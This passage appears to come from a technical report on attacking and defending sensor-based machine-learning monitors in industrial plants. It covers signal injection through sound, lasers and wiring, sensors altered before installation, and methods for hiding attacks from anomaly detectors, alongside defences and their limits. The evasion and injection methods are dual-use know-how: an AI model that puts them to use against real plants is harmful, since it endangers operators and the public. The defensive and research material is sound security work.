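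$$P(\text{all ten evaded}) = 0.6c + 0.6^{10}(1-c).$$

The attacker succeeds 6.5 percent of the time with $c=0.1$, about eleven times as often as with independent frames, and 30 percent of the time with $c=0.5$. Ten frames taken within a third of a second, from the same angle and under the same lamp, are likely to have a high $c$.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the alarm rule. The next table compares three rules against an attacker who can hide a real defect in 60 percent of frames and another who can make the model report a false defect in 10 percent.

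| Alarm sounds after | Real defect hidden, independent frames | Real defect hidden, identical frames | False alarm caused, independent frames | False alarm caused, identical frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 detection in 10 frames | 0.6% | 60% | 65% | 10% |
| 3 detections in 10 frames | 17% | 60% | 7% | 10% |
| 6 detections in 10 frames | 83% | 60% | 0.01% | 10% |

If the frames are independent, an alarm that sounds after a single detection makes defects hard to hide but false alarms easy to cause. Requiring six detections reverses this. A plant should choose the rule that guards against the more harmful error. If the frames are identical, the rule makes no difference, and the plant needs to vary them, for example by photographing each part from several angles or under different lamps.

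The cars that remember signs follow the first rule in the table. Wang and colleagues divide the approach to a sign into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise what it sees. If an attack works in stretch $i$ with probability $p_i$, they estimate its overall chance of success as

$$P(\text{hide}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m}p_i, \qquad P(\text{false sign}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i).$$

If an attack has an independent 50 percent chance of working in each of five stretches, hiding a sign succeeds 3 percent of the time because it must work in all five, while showing a false sign succeeds 97 percent of the time because it needs to work in only one.

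The researchers applied the first formula to the three hiding attacks, this time with full knowledge of the target models. The attacks had hidden a stop sign in 57, 87 and 48 percent of frames on average. They estimated the chances of hiding it for the whole approach at 7, 45 and 5 percent, respectively.

These estimates treat the stretches as independent, so they may be too low. In the tests on real cars, every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three, which suggests that results on the same car are closely related. To measure an attack's chance of success, a plant should count how many complete sequences the attack evades, not how many frames.

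### How a sensor mistakes another signal for a measurement

Out-of-band injection exploits flaws in the sensor itself. A typical sensor has a transducer that turns a physical quantity into a weak electrical signal, an amplifier, a filter that removes unwanted frequencies, and a converter that samples the signal and turns it into numbers. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) catalogue the flaws at each stage in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*.

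The transducer may respond to something it wasn't built to measure. Many accelerometers contain a tiny weight on springs, which moves when the housing accelerates. Sound at the weight's natural frequency also moves it, and the sensor outputs that movement as acceleration. Light can move the thin membrane in a microphone. Wires inside or around a sensor can pick up electromagnetic interference, which adds a false voltage to the transducer's signal.

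The amplifier can turn rapid interference into a steady error. An ideal amplifier multiplies its input $x$ by a constant, but a real one also adds a small distortion:

$$y \approx a_1x + a_2x^2.$$

Suppose the interference is a sine wave of amplitude $A$. The first term averages to zero, so a filter can remove it. The squared term doesn't cancel, because the square of the wave is never negative, and it averages to $a_2A^2/2$. The filter passes this constant because it looks like a genuine change in the measured quantity. An amplifier that reaches its upper limit before its lower one can cause a similar shift by cutting off only the tops of the wave.

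Sampling can also make fast interference look slow. If a wave completes exactly one cycle between samples, every sample catches it at the same point, and the data show a constant value. In general, a wave of frequency $f$ sampled at a rate $f_s$ appears at the frequency

$$f_{\text{apparent}} = |f-kf_s|,$$

where $k$ is the whole number closest to $f/f_s$. Software that receives only the samples cannot tell the false slow wave from a real one. A filter has to remove the fast wave before the converter samples it.

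### From useless readings to chosen ones

How much an attacker can do depends on how well they control the sensor's reading. Denial makes its output useless, for example by dazzling a camera. Crude spoofing produces a wrong reading that the attacker can't set exactly, such as an image with stripes across it. With precise control, the attacker chooses the reading and how it changes over time.

Even a crude disturbance can hide an object from a model, but it often won't produce the particular answer an attacker wants. Xiao and colleagues point out that AI models can tolerate some noise, and that a disturbance's effect on the model's answer is hard to predict. Attackers have therefore started choosing the injected signal by calculating its effect on the model. The averaged objective works here too, with $\delta$ as the injected signal and $s$ as the sensor's unintended response. An attacker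 who doesn't know the model's internal details can search for a signal by trial and error.

Precise control also requires the signal to reach the sensor in a predictable form. The table summarises the reach and limits that Xiao and colleagues found in published attacks.

| Attack medium | Reach in experiments | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and ultrasound | Up to about 20 m for microphones and 7.7 m for other sensors | For other sensors, attacker must know the target's natural frequency; equipment is often bulky |
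| Laser | More than 10 m for optical sensors, 25 m for microphones | Clear line of sight and steady aim |
| Electromagnetic interference through the air | Usually 1 m or less | Expensive equipment and knowledge of the target |
| Interference through wiring | Often several metres | Access to connected wiring and knowledge of the target |

The effect on a machine also depends on its control system. A controller that constantly corrects a machine's behaviour may ignore rapid false vibrations, because the machine can't respond that quickly. But if the controller accepts a slower false reading, it will correct for an error that doesn't exist. A camera stabiliser, for example, may start shaking the camera.

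### Reaching a sensor through the wiring

An attacker can use wiring to interfere with a sensor they cannot see or approach. In *PowerRadio*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2024) disturbed sensors through earth wiring that the sensors shared with other equipment, including equipment in another room. The attack still worked through 15 metres of wiring, the longest distance they tested.

The researchers changed the readings of all 17 sensors they tested, though by very different amounts. One accelerometer read 2 g when it should have read zero. They also put stripes across the images from eight surveillance cameras. Depending on the camera, the stripes hid a person from an object detector in 76 to 100 percent of frames. The most resistant camera had built-in noise reduction.

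The stripes were crude, but the same method was precise enough to feed intelligible speech into six of seven desktop microphones. The seventh produced unclear speech, which the researchers attribute to its circuit design and short internal wires.

The experiments used a test rig wired like a house, with its own power supply, so the 15-metre figure may not apply to a factory. Jiang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew which model of sensor was in use and could practise on a similar one, and they adjusted the attack for each device.

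### Altering a sensor before installation

An attacker with access to a sensor before it enters service, or during maintenance, could build in a weakness. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered 14 sensors so that an outside signal would later make them give false readings. The signal worked in 82 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the sensor. Some alterations made the false reading persist after the signal stopped, until someone reset the sensor.

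Altering the hardware extended what an attacker could do from outside. The attacker could block the sound on one microphone from 5.1 metres away, up from 0.5 metres, and falsely raise a temperature sensor's reading by as much as 27.1 °C, up from 5.6 °C. A light sensor's reading is normally easier to raise than to lower, but the altered sensors could report darkness in a lit room. A flame detector altered this way might falsely report that a burner had gone out.

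Until the signal arrived, the altered sensors' readings stayed within 3 percent of a normal sensor's on average, so they would probably pass an ordinary accuracy check. However, the researchers built most of the alterations as prototypes on circuit boards, which would have to be smaller to be hidden in a commercial product. They tested the most serious consequences, including a car crash and a loss of control in an aircraft, only in simulation.

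This attack requires earlier access, so it does not suit someone who has only a copied model and a place to stand near the machine. It matters more for plants that buy second-hand instruments or send sensors away for repair.

### Keeping interference out

Shielding blocks interference before it reaches the sensor. Metal casings keep out electromagnetic waves, opaque covers keep out lasers, and foam absorbs sound. But a sensor has to stay open to what it measures. A camera needs light, and a vibration sensor needs a firm connection to the machine. A metal casing also doesn't stop interference that arrives through the wiring, as in *PowerRadio*.

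Filtering removes signals outside the range the sensor should measure. The most useful filters sit before the amplifier and the converter, since those components can turn high-frequency interference into a believable reading. Operators can't easily add such a filter inside a finished sensor, and Xiao and colleagues note that datasheets don't document these weaknesses. Standard tests for electromagnetic compatibility cover only accidental interference over limited frequency ranges, and researchers have successfully attacked devices that passed them.

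Shielding and filtering don't help against a misleading scene, because the sensor is working correctly. The defence has to come from the model or from how the plant collects images. *ARMOR* describes a way to train a detector to rely on features of the object itself. In a test with printed patches and motion blur, an ordinary detector's confidence that a car was present fell to 0.11, compared with 0.59 for the specially trained one. The test used palm-sized toy cars because driving real cars fast in a small space would have been dangerous. The specially trained detector did worse than the ordinary one on blurred images without patches.

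### Detecting interference in a camera

Many image sensors contain a strip of permanently covered pixels. Because no light reaches them, their readings should stay almost constant, wherever the camera is pointed. Electromagnetic interference disturbs these pixels along with the rest of the image. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the covered pixels vary and flag a frame if the variation exceeds a threshold.

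They tested the method on four image sensors. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacked frames the detector misses equals the share of normal frames it wrongly flags. The last column shows how many false alarms this rate would produce on a camera taking 30 frames a second, if each flagged frame set off an alarm.

| Image sensor | Attacked frames missed | Normal frames wrongly flagged | False alarms per day |
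|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 2.7% | 2.7% | About 70,000 |
| IMX219 | 4.2% | 4.2% | About 109,000 |
| IMX708 | 0.9% | 0.9% | About 23,000 |
| IMX378 | 1.2% | 1.2% | About 31,000 |

A plant would therefore have to combine several frames before raising an alarm, and Zhang and colleagues suggest a majority vote. They calculate the chance that an attack goes undetected for 30 frames in a row as $0.027^{30}$, or less than one in $10^{47}$, again assuming that the frames are independent. But an attacker who finds a signal that barely disturbs the covered pixels could evade detection in every frame, so the true chance could be as high as 2.7 percent.

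The method is fast enough for a small device, taking about 0.14 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi. A neural network detected the attacks almost perfectly but took 100 to 200 milliseconds.

The tests also had limitations. Manufacturers rarely give users access to the covered pixels, so the researchers covered ordinary pixels. The antenna was never more than 20 centimetres from the sensor, and at 20 centimetres the interference no longer visibly affected the image. The researchers chose each threshold using the test results, so the error rates are somewhat lower than they would be on new data. Motors and welding equipment in a factory could raise the false-alarm rate further.

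### Checking the sensor with a secret signal

A device can check a reading by varying its sensor's operation in a secret pattern. It can then detect a signal from an attacker who doesn't know the pattern, because the signal won't follow it as a genuine measurement would. This works best for sensors that the device can control, such as those that send out light or sound and measure what comes back.

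Sampling at slightly random times is a related defence. An attacker who wants to create a steady false reading has to match the timing of the interference to the interval between samples. If the interval keeps changing, the samples catch the interference at different points, and the reading becomes noisy. The attacker may still make the sensor useless, but loses precise control over the reading. An anomaly detector is also more likely to detect the noise than a believable false value.

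Another option is a dummy circuit that picks up the same interference as the real sensor but doesn't respond to the quantity the sensor measures, so any signal in the dummy indicates interference. This suits simple sensors such as thermometers, but copying the electrical behaviour of a camera with millions of pixels is impractical. Small differences between the real and dummy circuits can also cause false alarms.

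Xiao and colleagues rate the effectiveness of such defences only as low, moderate or high, without giving detection or false-alarm rates. An operator who wants figures comparable with those for the covered pixels would have to measure these rates on the plant's own sensors.

Detecting an altered sensor requires different checks. Comparing its electrical properties with those of a trusted unit can reveal added components, but *SenTrojan* describes some changes that are too small to detect reliably this way. Exposing the sensor to unusual sound, light and interference may trigger the hidden behaviour, unless the trigger is a long or complicated signal.

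### Comparing different kinds of sensor

A second sensor can expose a false reading if the attack doesn't affect both in the same way. Two identical accelerometers on the pump offer little protection against sound, because they have nearly the same natural frequency. Two different models are better, because their natural frequencies usually differ. A sensor that measures a different quantity is better still. Cavitation changes the pump's suction pressure and may change the motor's current, so if an attacker falsifies only the vibration reading, it will conflict with the pressure reading and may conflict with the current reading.

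Sensors that share wiring can fail together even if they measure different things. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues consider extra sensors ineffective against interference through wiring. A plant that adds a pressure sensor to check the accelerometer should give the new sensor a separate power supply and keep its cables away from the accelerometer's.

The way software combines the readings also matters. Many systems give more weight to the sensor they consider more precise. For two sensors with error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the usual weight for the first is

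$$w_1=\frac{1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}.$$

If two sensors have variances of 1 and 4, weighting them by inverse variance gives the first sensor 80 percent of the weight. An attacker who shifts its reading by 10 units therefore shifts the combined result by 8. Researchers have exploited this in a vehicle navigation system, where false satellite positions dominated the combined result whenever the estimates from the other sensors were uncertain. The software should therefore check whether the sensors agree before it combines their readings, and raise an alarm if they don't.

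## Can manipulated readings deceive models of an industrial process?

An attacker who falsifies a few of a plant's sensor readings can often hide a dangerous condition from the model that monitors the process. In one experiment on a water network, a detector raised the alarm for 68 percent of the time that attacks were under way, but for 12 percent when an attacker with full knowledge of the detector changed four of its 82 inputs. Most researchers have changed the readings digitally. Signal injection could produce some of the same false values physically, but with less control.

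### How process readings differ from pictures

Physics ties a plant's readings together much more tightly than anything ties the pixels of a photograph. In a water tank with inflow $q_{\text{in}}$ and outflow $q_{\text{out}}$, the volume $V$ changes over a time $\Delta t$ by

$$V_{t+\Delta t} - V_t = (q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t.$$

If 10 litres a second flow into a tank and 6 flow out, the tank gains 240 litres a minute. If an attacker freezes the level reading to hide an overflow, it will be 240 litres below the volume implied by the flow readings after one minute, and the gap will keep growing. The attacker could falsify a flow reading too, but that may conflict with the pump's status or with the level of the tank upstream. The false values also have to change believably over time, since a tank can't empty in a second.

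Attacks on image classifiers usually change every pixel slightly. In a plant, an attacker is more likely to control a few channels and to be able to change them a lot. For a change $\delta$ to the readings, the two limits are

$$|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta_i \neq 0 \ \text{ for at most } k \text{ channels}.$$

A model that withstands small changes to every channel may still fail when one channel is completely false. It is realistic to assume that an attacker in a plant controls only some channels, because different controllers handle different sensors. In a water network, the pumping station may be kilometres from the reservoir, so someone who breaks into one site controls only that site's readings.

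False readings can also change the plant's behavior if they reach its controllers. For example, a false level reading may cause a PLC to start a pump, which changes the real process and the readings that follow. An attacker who alters only the copy sent to the monitoring system avoids this, because the controllers still receive the true values.

### How a detector decides that readings are abnormal

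Anomaly detectors learn mainly from normal readings because plants have few, if any, recordings of attacks. A reconstruction-based detector uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. After training on normal data, it reproduces familiar readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. For $n$ readings $x_i$ and their reconstructions $\hat x_i$, the detector calculates the average squared error and compares it with a threshold $\theta$:

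$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat x_i)^2, \qquad \text{alarm if } E > \theta.$$

A common choice for $\theta$ is the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data. About 0.5 percent of normal readings then have errors above $\theta$, which would cause about 432 false alarms a day at one reading a second. To avoid this, the detector averages the error over a longer window, such as a minute.

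Averaging over channels can help an attacker hide a manipulated reading. Suppose the detector monitors 82 readings, each ranging from 0 to 1. An error of 0.3 in one reading adds as much to $E$ as an error of 0.033 in every reading. A large false change in one channel can therefore look like slight noise across the plant, as long as it doesn't make the reconstruction of the other channels worse.

### Hiding attacks on two water networks

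*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* reports the founding experiments on deceiving these detectors. The researchers used 43 channels of data from BATADAL, a simulated water network, and 82 from WADI, a physical testbed in Singapore. Both datasets include attacks on the process, such as harmful commands to pumps and valves. The researchers compared three methods of altering the readings recorded during these attacks to make them look normal.

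- In a replay attack, the attacker substitutes readings from an earlier, normal day.
- A white-box attacker knows the detector and its threshold, and repeatedly adjusts whichever reading has the largest error until the average is low enough.
- A black-box attacker trains an autoencoder on intercepted normal readings, passes the abnormal readings through it, and sends on the more normal-looking output. This needs no queries to the detector.

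The table shows recall, the share of attack time steps that the detector flagged. The detector's false-alarm rate before the manipulation was about 1 percent on both datasets.

| Attacker's method | Channels the attacker can change | Recall, BATADAL | Recall, WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | None | 60% | 68% |
| Replay | All | 0% | 7% |
| Replay | One PLC's sensors | 36% | 64% |
| White-box | All | 14% | 7% |
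| White-box | One PLC's sensors | 34% | 12% |
| Black-box | All | 14% | 31% |
| Black-box, reads all channels | One PLC's sensors | 34% | 36% |
| Black-box, reads only the channels it changes | One PLC's sensors | 39% | 45% |

Replay works best for an attacker who controls every channel, because the detector then receives genuine normal data. If the attacker controls only some channels, the replayed readings can contradict the current readings from the others. When the researchers replayed selected groups of channels in the simulated network, the detector usually flagged more time steps than it had without any concealment, until the group included 40 of the 43 channels.

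The black-box method is more worrying for a plant because it requires only a recording of normal operation. About 16 hours of WADI data were enough to cut recall to 24 percent. The attacker's network produced each set of false readings in about 5 milliseconds, fast enough to keep up with WADI, which produces new readings every second.

Like success rates for single camera frames, these figures don't show how often a whole attack would escape notice. If the detector flags 12 percent of the time steps in a 20-minute attack, operators still get more than two minutes of alarms.

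In a live test, the researchers ran the detector on the WADI testbed and disturbed the process in five ways, for between 1 and 22 minutes each. The detector detected four of the five disturbances without concealment and none with white-box or black-box concealment. However, the attacker could change every reading, and the researchers simulated the falsification instead of breaking into the network.

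The attacker's knowledge of the detector also made a large difference in a newer test on industrial equipment. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) attacked five neural-network detectors on a liquid-mixing testbed with a Siemens PLC. Depending on the detector, recall fell by 17 to 28 percent against a black-box attacker, 29 to 69 percent against a grey-box attacker, and up to 99.95 percent against a white-box attacker. The test did not include detectors that check physical rules.

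### Manipulations that ignore the physics

Some detectors accept readings that no working plant would produce. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested four published detectors that don't use deep learning. During attacks, they replaced a sensor's readings with an old recording, its average value held constant, or random values with its usual average and spread. An attacker can prepare all three in advance without understanding the process.

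| What the detector examines | Recall, true readings | Recall, replay | Recall, constant value | Recall, random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor's recent pattern | 63% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| One sensor's next value, compared with a prediction | 28% | 0.5% | 0% | 31% |
| Rules found automatically in data from many sensors | 47% | 1% | 0.05% | 49% |
| Three sensors, each at two different times | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

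A constant value deceived the prediction-based detector because a flat line is easy to predict. It deceived the rule-based detector because many of the rules apply only when something happens, such as a valve opening, and a plant with constant readings appears to have stopped. Falsifying four of 43 channels was enough to cut that detector's recall to about 1 percent.

The detector in the last row of the table resisted manipulation because it compares sensors with each other and compares each sensor's value with its value 100 time steps later. Constant values evaded it when Erba and Tippenhauer removed the comparison over time, and all three manipulations evaded it when they removed the comparison between sensors. The full version failed only against an attacker who replayed all three sensors. Replaying two left recall at 77 percent.

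The evidence for this design is encouraging but limited, since it comes from three sensors in a simulated plant. The poor results for two of the other detectors depend on how accurately Erba and Tippenhauer rebuilt them. They could not reproduce the published performance of the rule-based detector on two datasets, so they tested it on a third.

### Deceiving vibration-based fault diagnosis

Two experiments from 2021 resemble the pump monitor more closely. Both used public vibration recordings of motor bearings, some with deliberate damage to the balls or to the inner or outer ring.

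Chen and Yan (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, attacked six neural networks that identified a bearing's condition with more than 99 percent accuracy. They had full knowledge of each model and could change all 2,048 values in a recording. Their stronger method produced a wrong answer in 92 to almost 100 percent of cases, but the disturbances had roughly 13 to 25 percent as much energy as the original signal, by the paper's own measure. To reproduce one physically, an attacker would have to shake the machine strongly and match a precise pattern at 12,000 samples a second.

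Making a model give a particular wrong answer was harder. The same method succeeded 0 to 31 percent of the time on five of the models and 96.5 percent on the sixth, which lacked a normalisation step that rescales values inside the network. Adding such a step made it more resistant. Chen and Yan also found it easy to make one fault look like another but hard to make a fault look normal, which an attacker would need to do to hide damage.

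The other experiment, in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*, supports the same conclusion. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021) assumed a grey-box attacker who knows which twelve vibration features a monitor uses and has similar training data, but doesn't know the model. The attacker designed the changes on a surrogate model. One type of model was almost unaffected, while another's F1 score fell from 0.96 to 0.52. The F1 score reflects both missed faults and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

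With a moderate disturbance, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) misclassified 498 of 658 healthy recordings as faulty, but only 3 of 3,693 faulty recordings as healthy. So the attack mainly caused false alarms and made the model confuse one fault with another. The attack was designed to cause any wrong answer, and an attacker who specifically wanted to hide faults might hide more of them.

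The attack also changed each feature separately, even though some depend on others. The crest factor, for example, is the vibration's peak divided by its RMS value. The altered features may therefore describe a vibration that can't exist, and a monitor could check for such contradictions. An attacker who shakes the machine avoids these contradictions but can't choose each feature independently.

### The least evidence per unit of harm

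A detector can perform well against random faults and still miss the changes that do the most damage. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this weakness by the visibility margin, which is the least evidence a manipulation must give the detector per unit of harm it does.

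Let $b$ be the attacker's changes to the channels they control. For small changes, the detector's residual shifts by $Jb$, where the matrix $J$ contains its sensitivity to each change. The harm is $u^{\mathsf T}b$, where $u$ describes how strongly each change pushes a second model, such as one that judges the pump's condition, towards a dangerous mistake. If the residual's noise is equal in all directions, the margin is

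$$\Gamma = \min_{u^{\mathsf T}b\,=\,1}\lVert Jb\rVert .$$

If every change affects the residual at least slightly, the minimum has an exact formula:

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{u^{\mathsf T}(J^{\mathsf T}J)^{-1}u}}.$$

A case with two channels shows what the margin adds. Let

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix},$$

so that the detector is 100 times as sensitive to the first channel as to the second. If the harm depends only on the first channel, one unit of harm requires a change of 1 there, which shifts the residual by 1. The margin is 1. If the harm depends only on the second, the same change does the same harm but shifts the residual by 0.01, so the margin is 0.01.

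Suppose the alarm sounds when the residual shifts by 0.5. The attacker can do 0.5 units of harm through the first channel before the alarm, but 50 through the second, provided that the channel can move that far and the response stays linear. If the harm depends equally on both channels, $u=(1,1)$ and

$$\Gamma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+10{,}000}}\approx 0.01.$$

The attacker would put 99.99 percent of the change into the second channel, so the detector's high sensitivity to the first would give almost no protection. The detector might still do well in an ordinary test, because a random disturbance of both channels usually changes the first enough to set off the alarm.

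Chebolu and colleagues found this pattern in data from a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. Four models assessed the condition of its cooler, valve, pump and accumulator (a vessel that stores fluid under pressure). The attacker could rescale the signal from each compromised channel and add a constant to it. A detector with eight residual values flagged 82.8 percent of random single-channel corruptions, with a false-alarm rate of 3.2 percent.

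The researchers then paired each of the four models with groups of one to four compromised channels. In 64.7 percent of the pairs, the detector had a first-order blind spot, meaning that some combination of small changes altered the model's output but, to a linear approximation, left the residual unchanged.

Detectors have blind spots partly because an attacker can make more adjustments than there are residual values. An attacker with four channels has eight adjustments, two per channel. If the detector has only four residual values, at least four independent combinations of those adjustments leave all four values unchanged to first order. Detectors with four or fewer residual values had blind spots in at least 98.9 percent of the pairs, while a version that kept all 85 residual values had none.

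A detector without exact blind spots can still have weak ones. Two neural-network detectors had no exact blind spots, but attacks succeeded against 24 to 39 of 128 combinations of channels and task, depending on the detector and the data split. The danger also depends on the task. When the same two channels were compromised, one for temperature and one for vibration, the margin was about 450 times lower for the accumulator model than for the cooler model. The attack changed the accumulator model's output more than 100 times as much as the cooler model's.

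A low margin doesn't prove that an attack will work, because the attacker may need a larger change than the channel allows. Chebolu and colleagues therefore also ran complete attacks. Attacks that followed the margin made a component look healthier than it was in 12 to 17 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 7 percent for attacks designed only to avoid the alarm. They also set off the alarm more often, in about half of cases, but the share that did harm without setting it off was still higher than for the alarm-avoiding attacks in four of the five data splits.

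Most of the attacks assumed full knowledge of the models. Attacks designed on surrogate models did between about a third and all of the harm that full-knowledge attacks did. The researchers did not test physical compromise of the sensors or fully black-box attacks. An operator has the models, which an attacker may not, and can use the margin to decide which groups of sensors to audit first.

### Checking readings against physical rules

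A physical invariant is a relationship that holds whenever the process works properly, such as the balance between a tank's level and its flows. Engineers can program these relationships directly into a PLC as rules. One of 23 rules for SWaT, a water-treatment testbed in Singapore, requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the first tank's level reaches 500 millimetres or less.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), Jia, Wang and colleagues tested neural-network detectors combined with rule checks. Known attacks, which add a little noise to every sensor and actuator value, had limited success because the altered data often broke a rule. The researchers then added a search for combinations of actuator values that also satisfied the rules. This improved attack passed the rule checks and cut the detectors' accuracy by about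 50 percent on average. The attacker had to be an insider who fully knew the neural network, could alter data throughout the plant, and could test whether the altered data passed the rules.

A rule guarantees an alarm whenever the reported readings violate it, however the attacker chose them. It gives no protection against false readings that are consistent with one another. It also needs a tolerance for leaks and inaccurate meters, which a patient attacker can exploit. If the tank's balance may be off by 0.1 litres a second, 8,640 litres a day can go missing without breaking the rule. Checking the total over a day as well as each minute would narrow this gap, because random meter errors partly cancel out over time, although constant errors do not.

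A conservation law helps less when the attacker controls more sensors. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, measured this for pedestrian counters in Melbourne, using the rule that people who enter a junction must also leave it. Against an attacker who knew the whole system, the rule reduced the worst undetected error by 54 percent when one counter was compromised, but by only 19 percent when a third were.

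When the researchers replaced the street map with a network based only on the distance between counters, the reduction fell to 9 percent. The benefit therefore came mostly from the conservation law rather than from comparing nearby sensors. A plant might benefit more than the city did, because counters covered only 1.18 percent of Melbourne's walkable street segments, while a tank often has a meter on each side.

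### Adding an independent measurement

An independent sensor helps most where the existing detector is least sensitive. In the two-channel example, suppose the operator adds a sensor that responds to the second channel with a sensitivity of 0.5. The margin for harm through that channel rises from 0.01 to

$$\Gamma=\sqrt{0.01^2+0.5^2}\approx 0.5,$$

so the attacker must reveal 50 times as much evidence for the same harm. The same sensor on the first channel would raise a margin of 1 to only about 1.12.

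Chebolu and colleagues proved that adding an independent check can never lower the margin. They tried it on a model that predicts crop yields from five sources of data. Six of the 31 possible groups of compromised sources had a harmful blind spot. A direct check on the fertiliser data reduced that number to two, and a further check on the acreage data removed the last two.

The guarantee applies to small changes, provided the attacker can't alter the new measurement. A second sensor that reports through the same compromised PLC may add no protection, so it needs its own data path as well as separate wiring.

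### Training on manipulated readings

Habibollahi Najaf Abadi used adversarial training on the bearing monitors, altering 20 percent of their training data. The monitors then did better against disturbances of every size tested. The test used the same attack method as the training, so it gives little evidence of how the monitors would handle a different attack.

Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues attacked six anomaly detectors in a more recent study, *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*. The detectors were trained on data from electric-vehicle charging stations or from sensors in a simulated clean room, and the researchers designed their changes to the readings on a surrogate model. One detector at first flagged 92 percent of the anomalies in the charging data, but its detection rate fell to 84 percent and then 69 percent as the researchers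 allowed larger changes. Existing methods for spotting manipulated inputs did not work reliably across different models and attacks. Training with a small number of slightly altered examples improved detection considerably and added little computation.

Jia and colleagues had less success with training on manipulated data, which seldom helped their detectors recognise the attacks unless the attacker had added a lot of noise. The researchers in the first water-network experiments concluded that adversarial training doesn't apply to detectors that learn only from normal data, because that data contains no examples of attacks to manipulate.

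Hojjati and Armanfard (2026), in *ARTA*, partly get round this by training a detector on manipulated normal data. A second neural network looks for the short stretches of a normal recording that most raise the detector's anomaly score when replaced by the sensor's average. The detector learns to keep its score low despite the replacement. Across ten datasets, this raised the average detection score from 0.23 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect. It also made the detector less sensitive to random noise and sensor drift.

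However, this training teaches the detector not to raise false alarms on normal data, whereas an attacker who wants to hide a fault tries to lower the score of abnormal data. Hojjati and Armanfard tested the detector against random noise but not against an attacker who adapts to it, and they state that their mathematical analysis gives no global guarantee of robustness.

### Certified detection

A certified detector comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter its answer. Unlike a test against known attacks, the proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The usual technique, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the detector on each, and uses the median score. A small manipulation can't shift the median far, because the added noise hides most of the difference between the true and false readings.

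If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, an alarm survives every change of total size $r$ or less as long as the share of noisy copies that exceed the threshold is greater than

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $r=0.25$, the required share is 69 percent, plus an allowance for sampling error. The same reasoning protects a normal result against an attacker who wants to cause a false alarm.

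The total size of a change is a poor measure for sensor data, because delaying a signal by one time step can change almost every value. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) develops a certificate based on dynamic time warping, which stretches two signals to align them before measuring the difference between them. Converting the guarantee to this measure reduces the change it covers, and if the signal varies too much between neighbouring time steps, there is no guarantee.

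The share of inputs with any guarantee ranged from about 11 to more than 99 percent, depending on the detector and dataset. A high share can be misleading, because the certificate guarantees only that the detector's answer will not change, even if that answer is wrong. On one set of credit-card data, Liu and colleagues certified 99.86 percent of inputs, but the detector's F1 score fell from 0.19 to 0.003, which made it useless.

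On a water dataset, the effect on ordinary performance was mixed. One detector kept its F1 score of 0.51 with more than 99 percent of inputs certified, while another's fell from 0.78 to 0.55. The next table shows how a third detector performed against a strong attack.

| Dataset | F1 score, no attack or defence | F1 score, attack without defence | F1 score, attack with certified defence |
|---|---|---|---|
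| Spacecraft (MSL) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Computer servers (SMD) | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Water (NIPS-TS-WATER) | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Single-sensor benchmark (UCR-1) | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

The defence helped on all four datasets, but these attacks were larger than the average change that the certificates cover, so the certificates do not guarantee the scores. Liu and colleagues also counted a whole anomaly as detected if the detector flagged part of it, a scoring method that Hojjati and Armanfard criticise for inflating results.

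A certificate for small changes does not cover an attacker who replaces one channel's readings with false values, which is the more likely threat in many plants. The method also has to run the model on 1,000 noisy copies of the input for each decision. A monitor like the pump's, with a new window every 2.5 seconds, would have 2.5 milliseconds for each copy. Liu and colleagues ran their tests on data-centre graphics processors, so a plant might have to send a small sensor's readings to a more powerful computer for certified detection.

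## Has this happened, and would an attacker bother?

Attackers have falsified readings at industrial sites, copied files from controllers and deceived AI models. But no attacker in the best-known industrial incidents did all three steps of copying a model, practising on the copy and deceiving the original. Attackers usually have easier options, but copying a model could be worth the effort if many sites use the same device or if the attacker has to stay unnoticed for months.

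### What attackers have done so far

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the classic case of falsified readings. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant in Natanz while replaying recordings of normal operation, so operators saw nothing wrong. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested it on centrifuges of nearly the same type. Some attackers will therefore build a test bench, but Stuxnet deceived people and conventional software, not a learned model.

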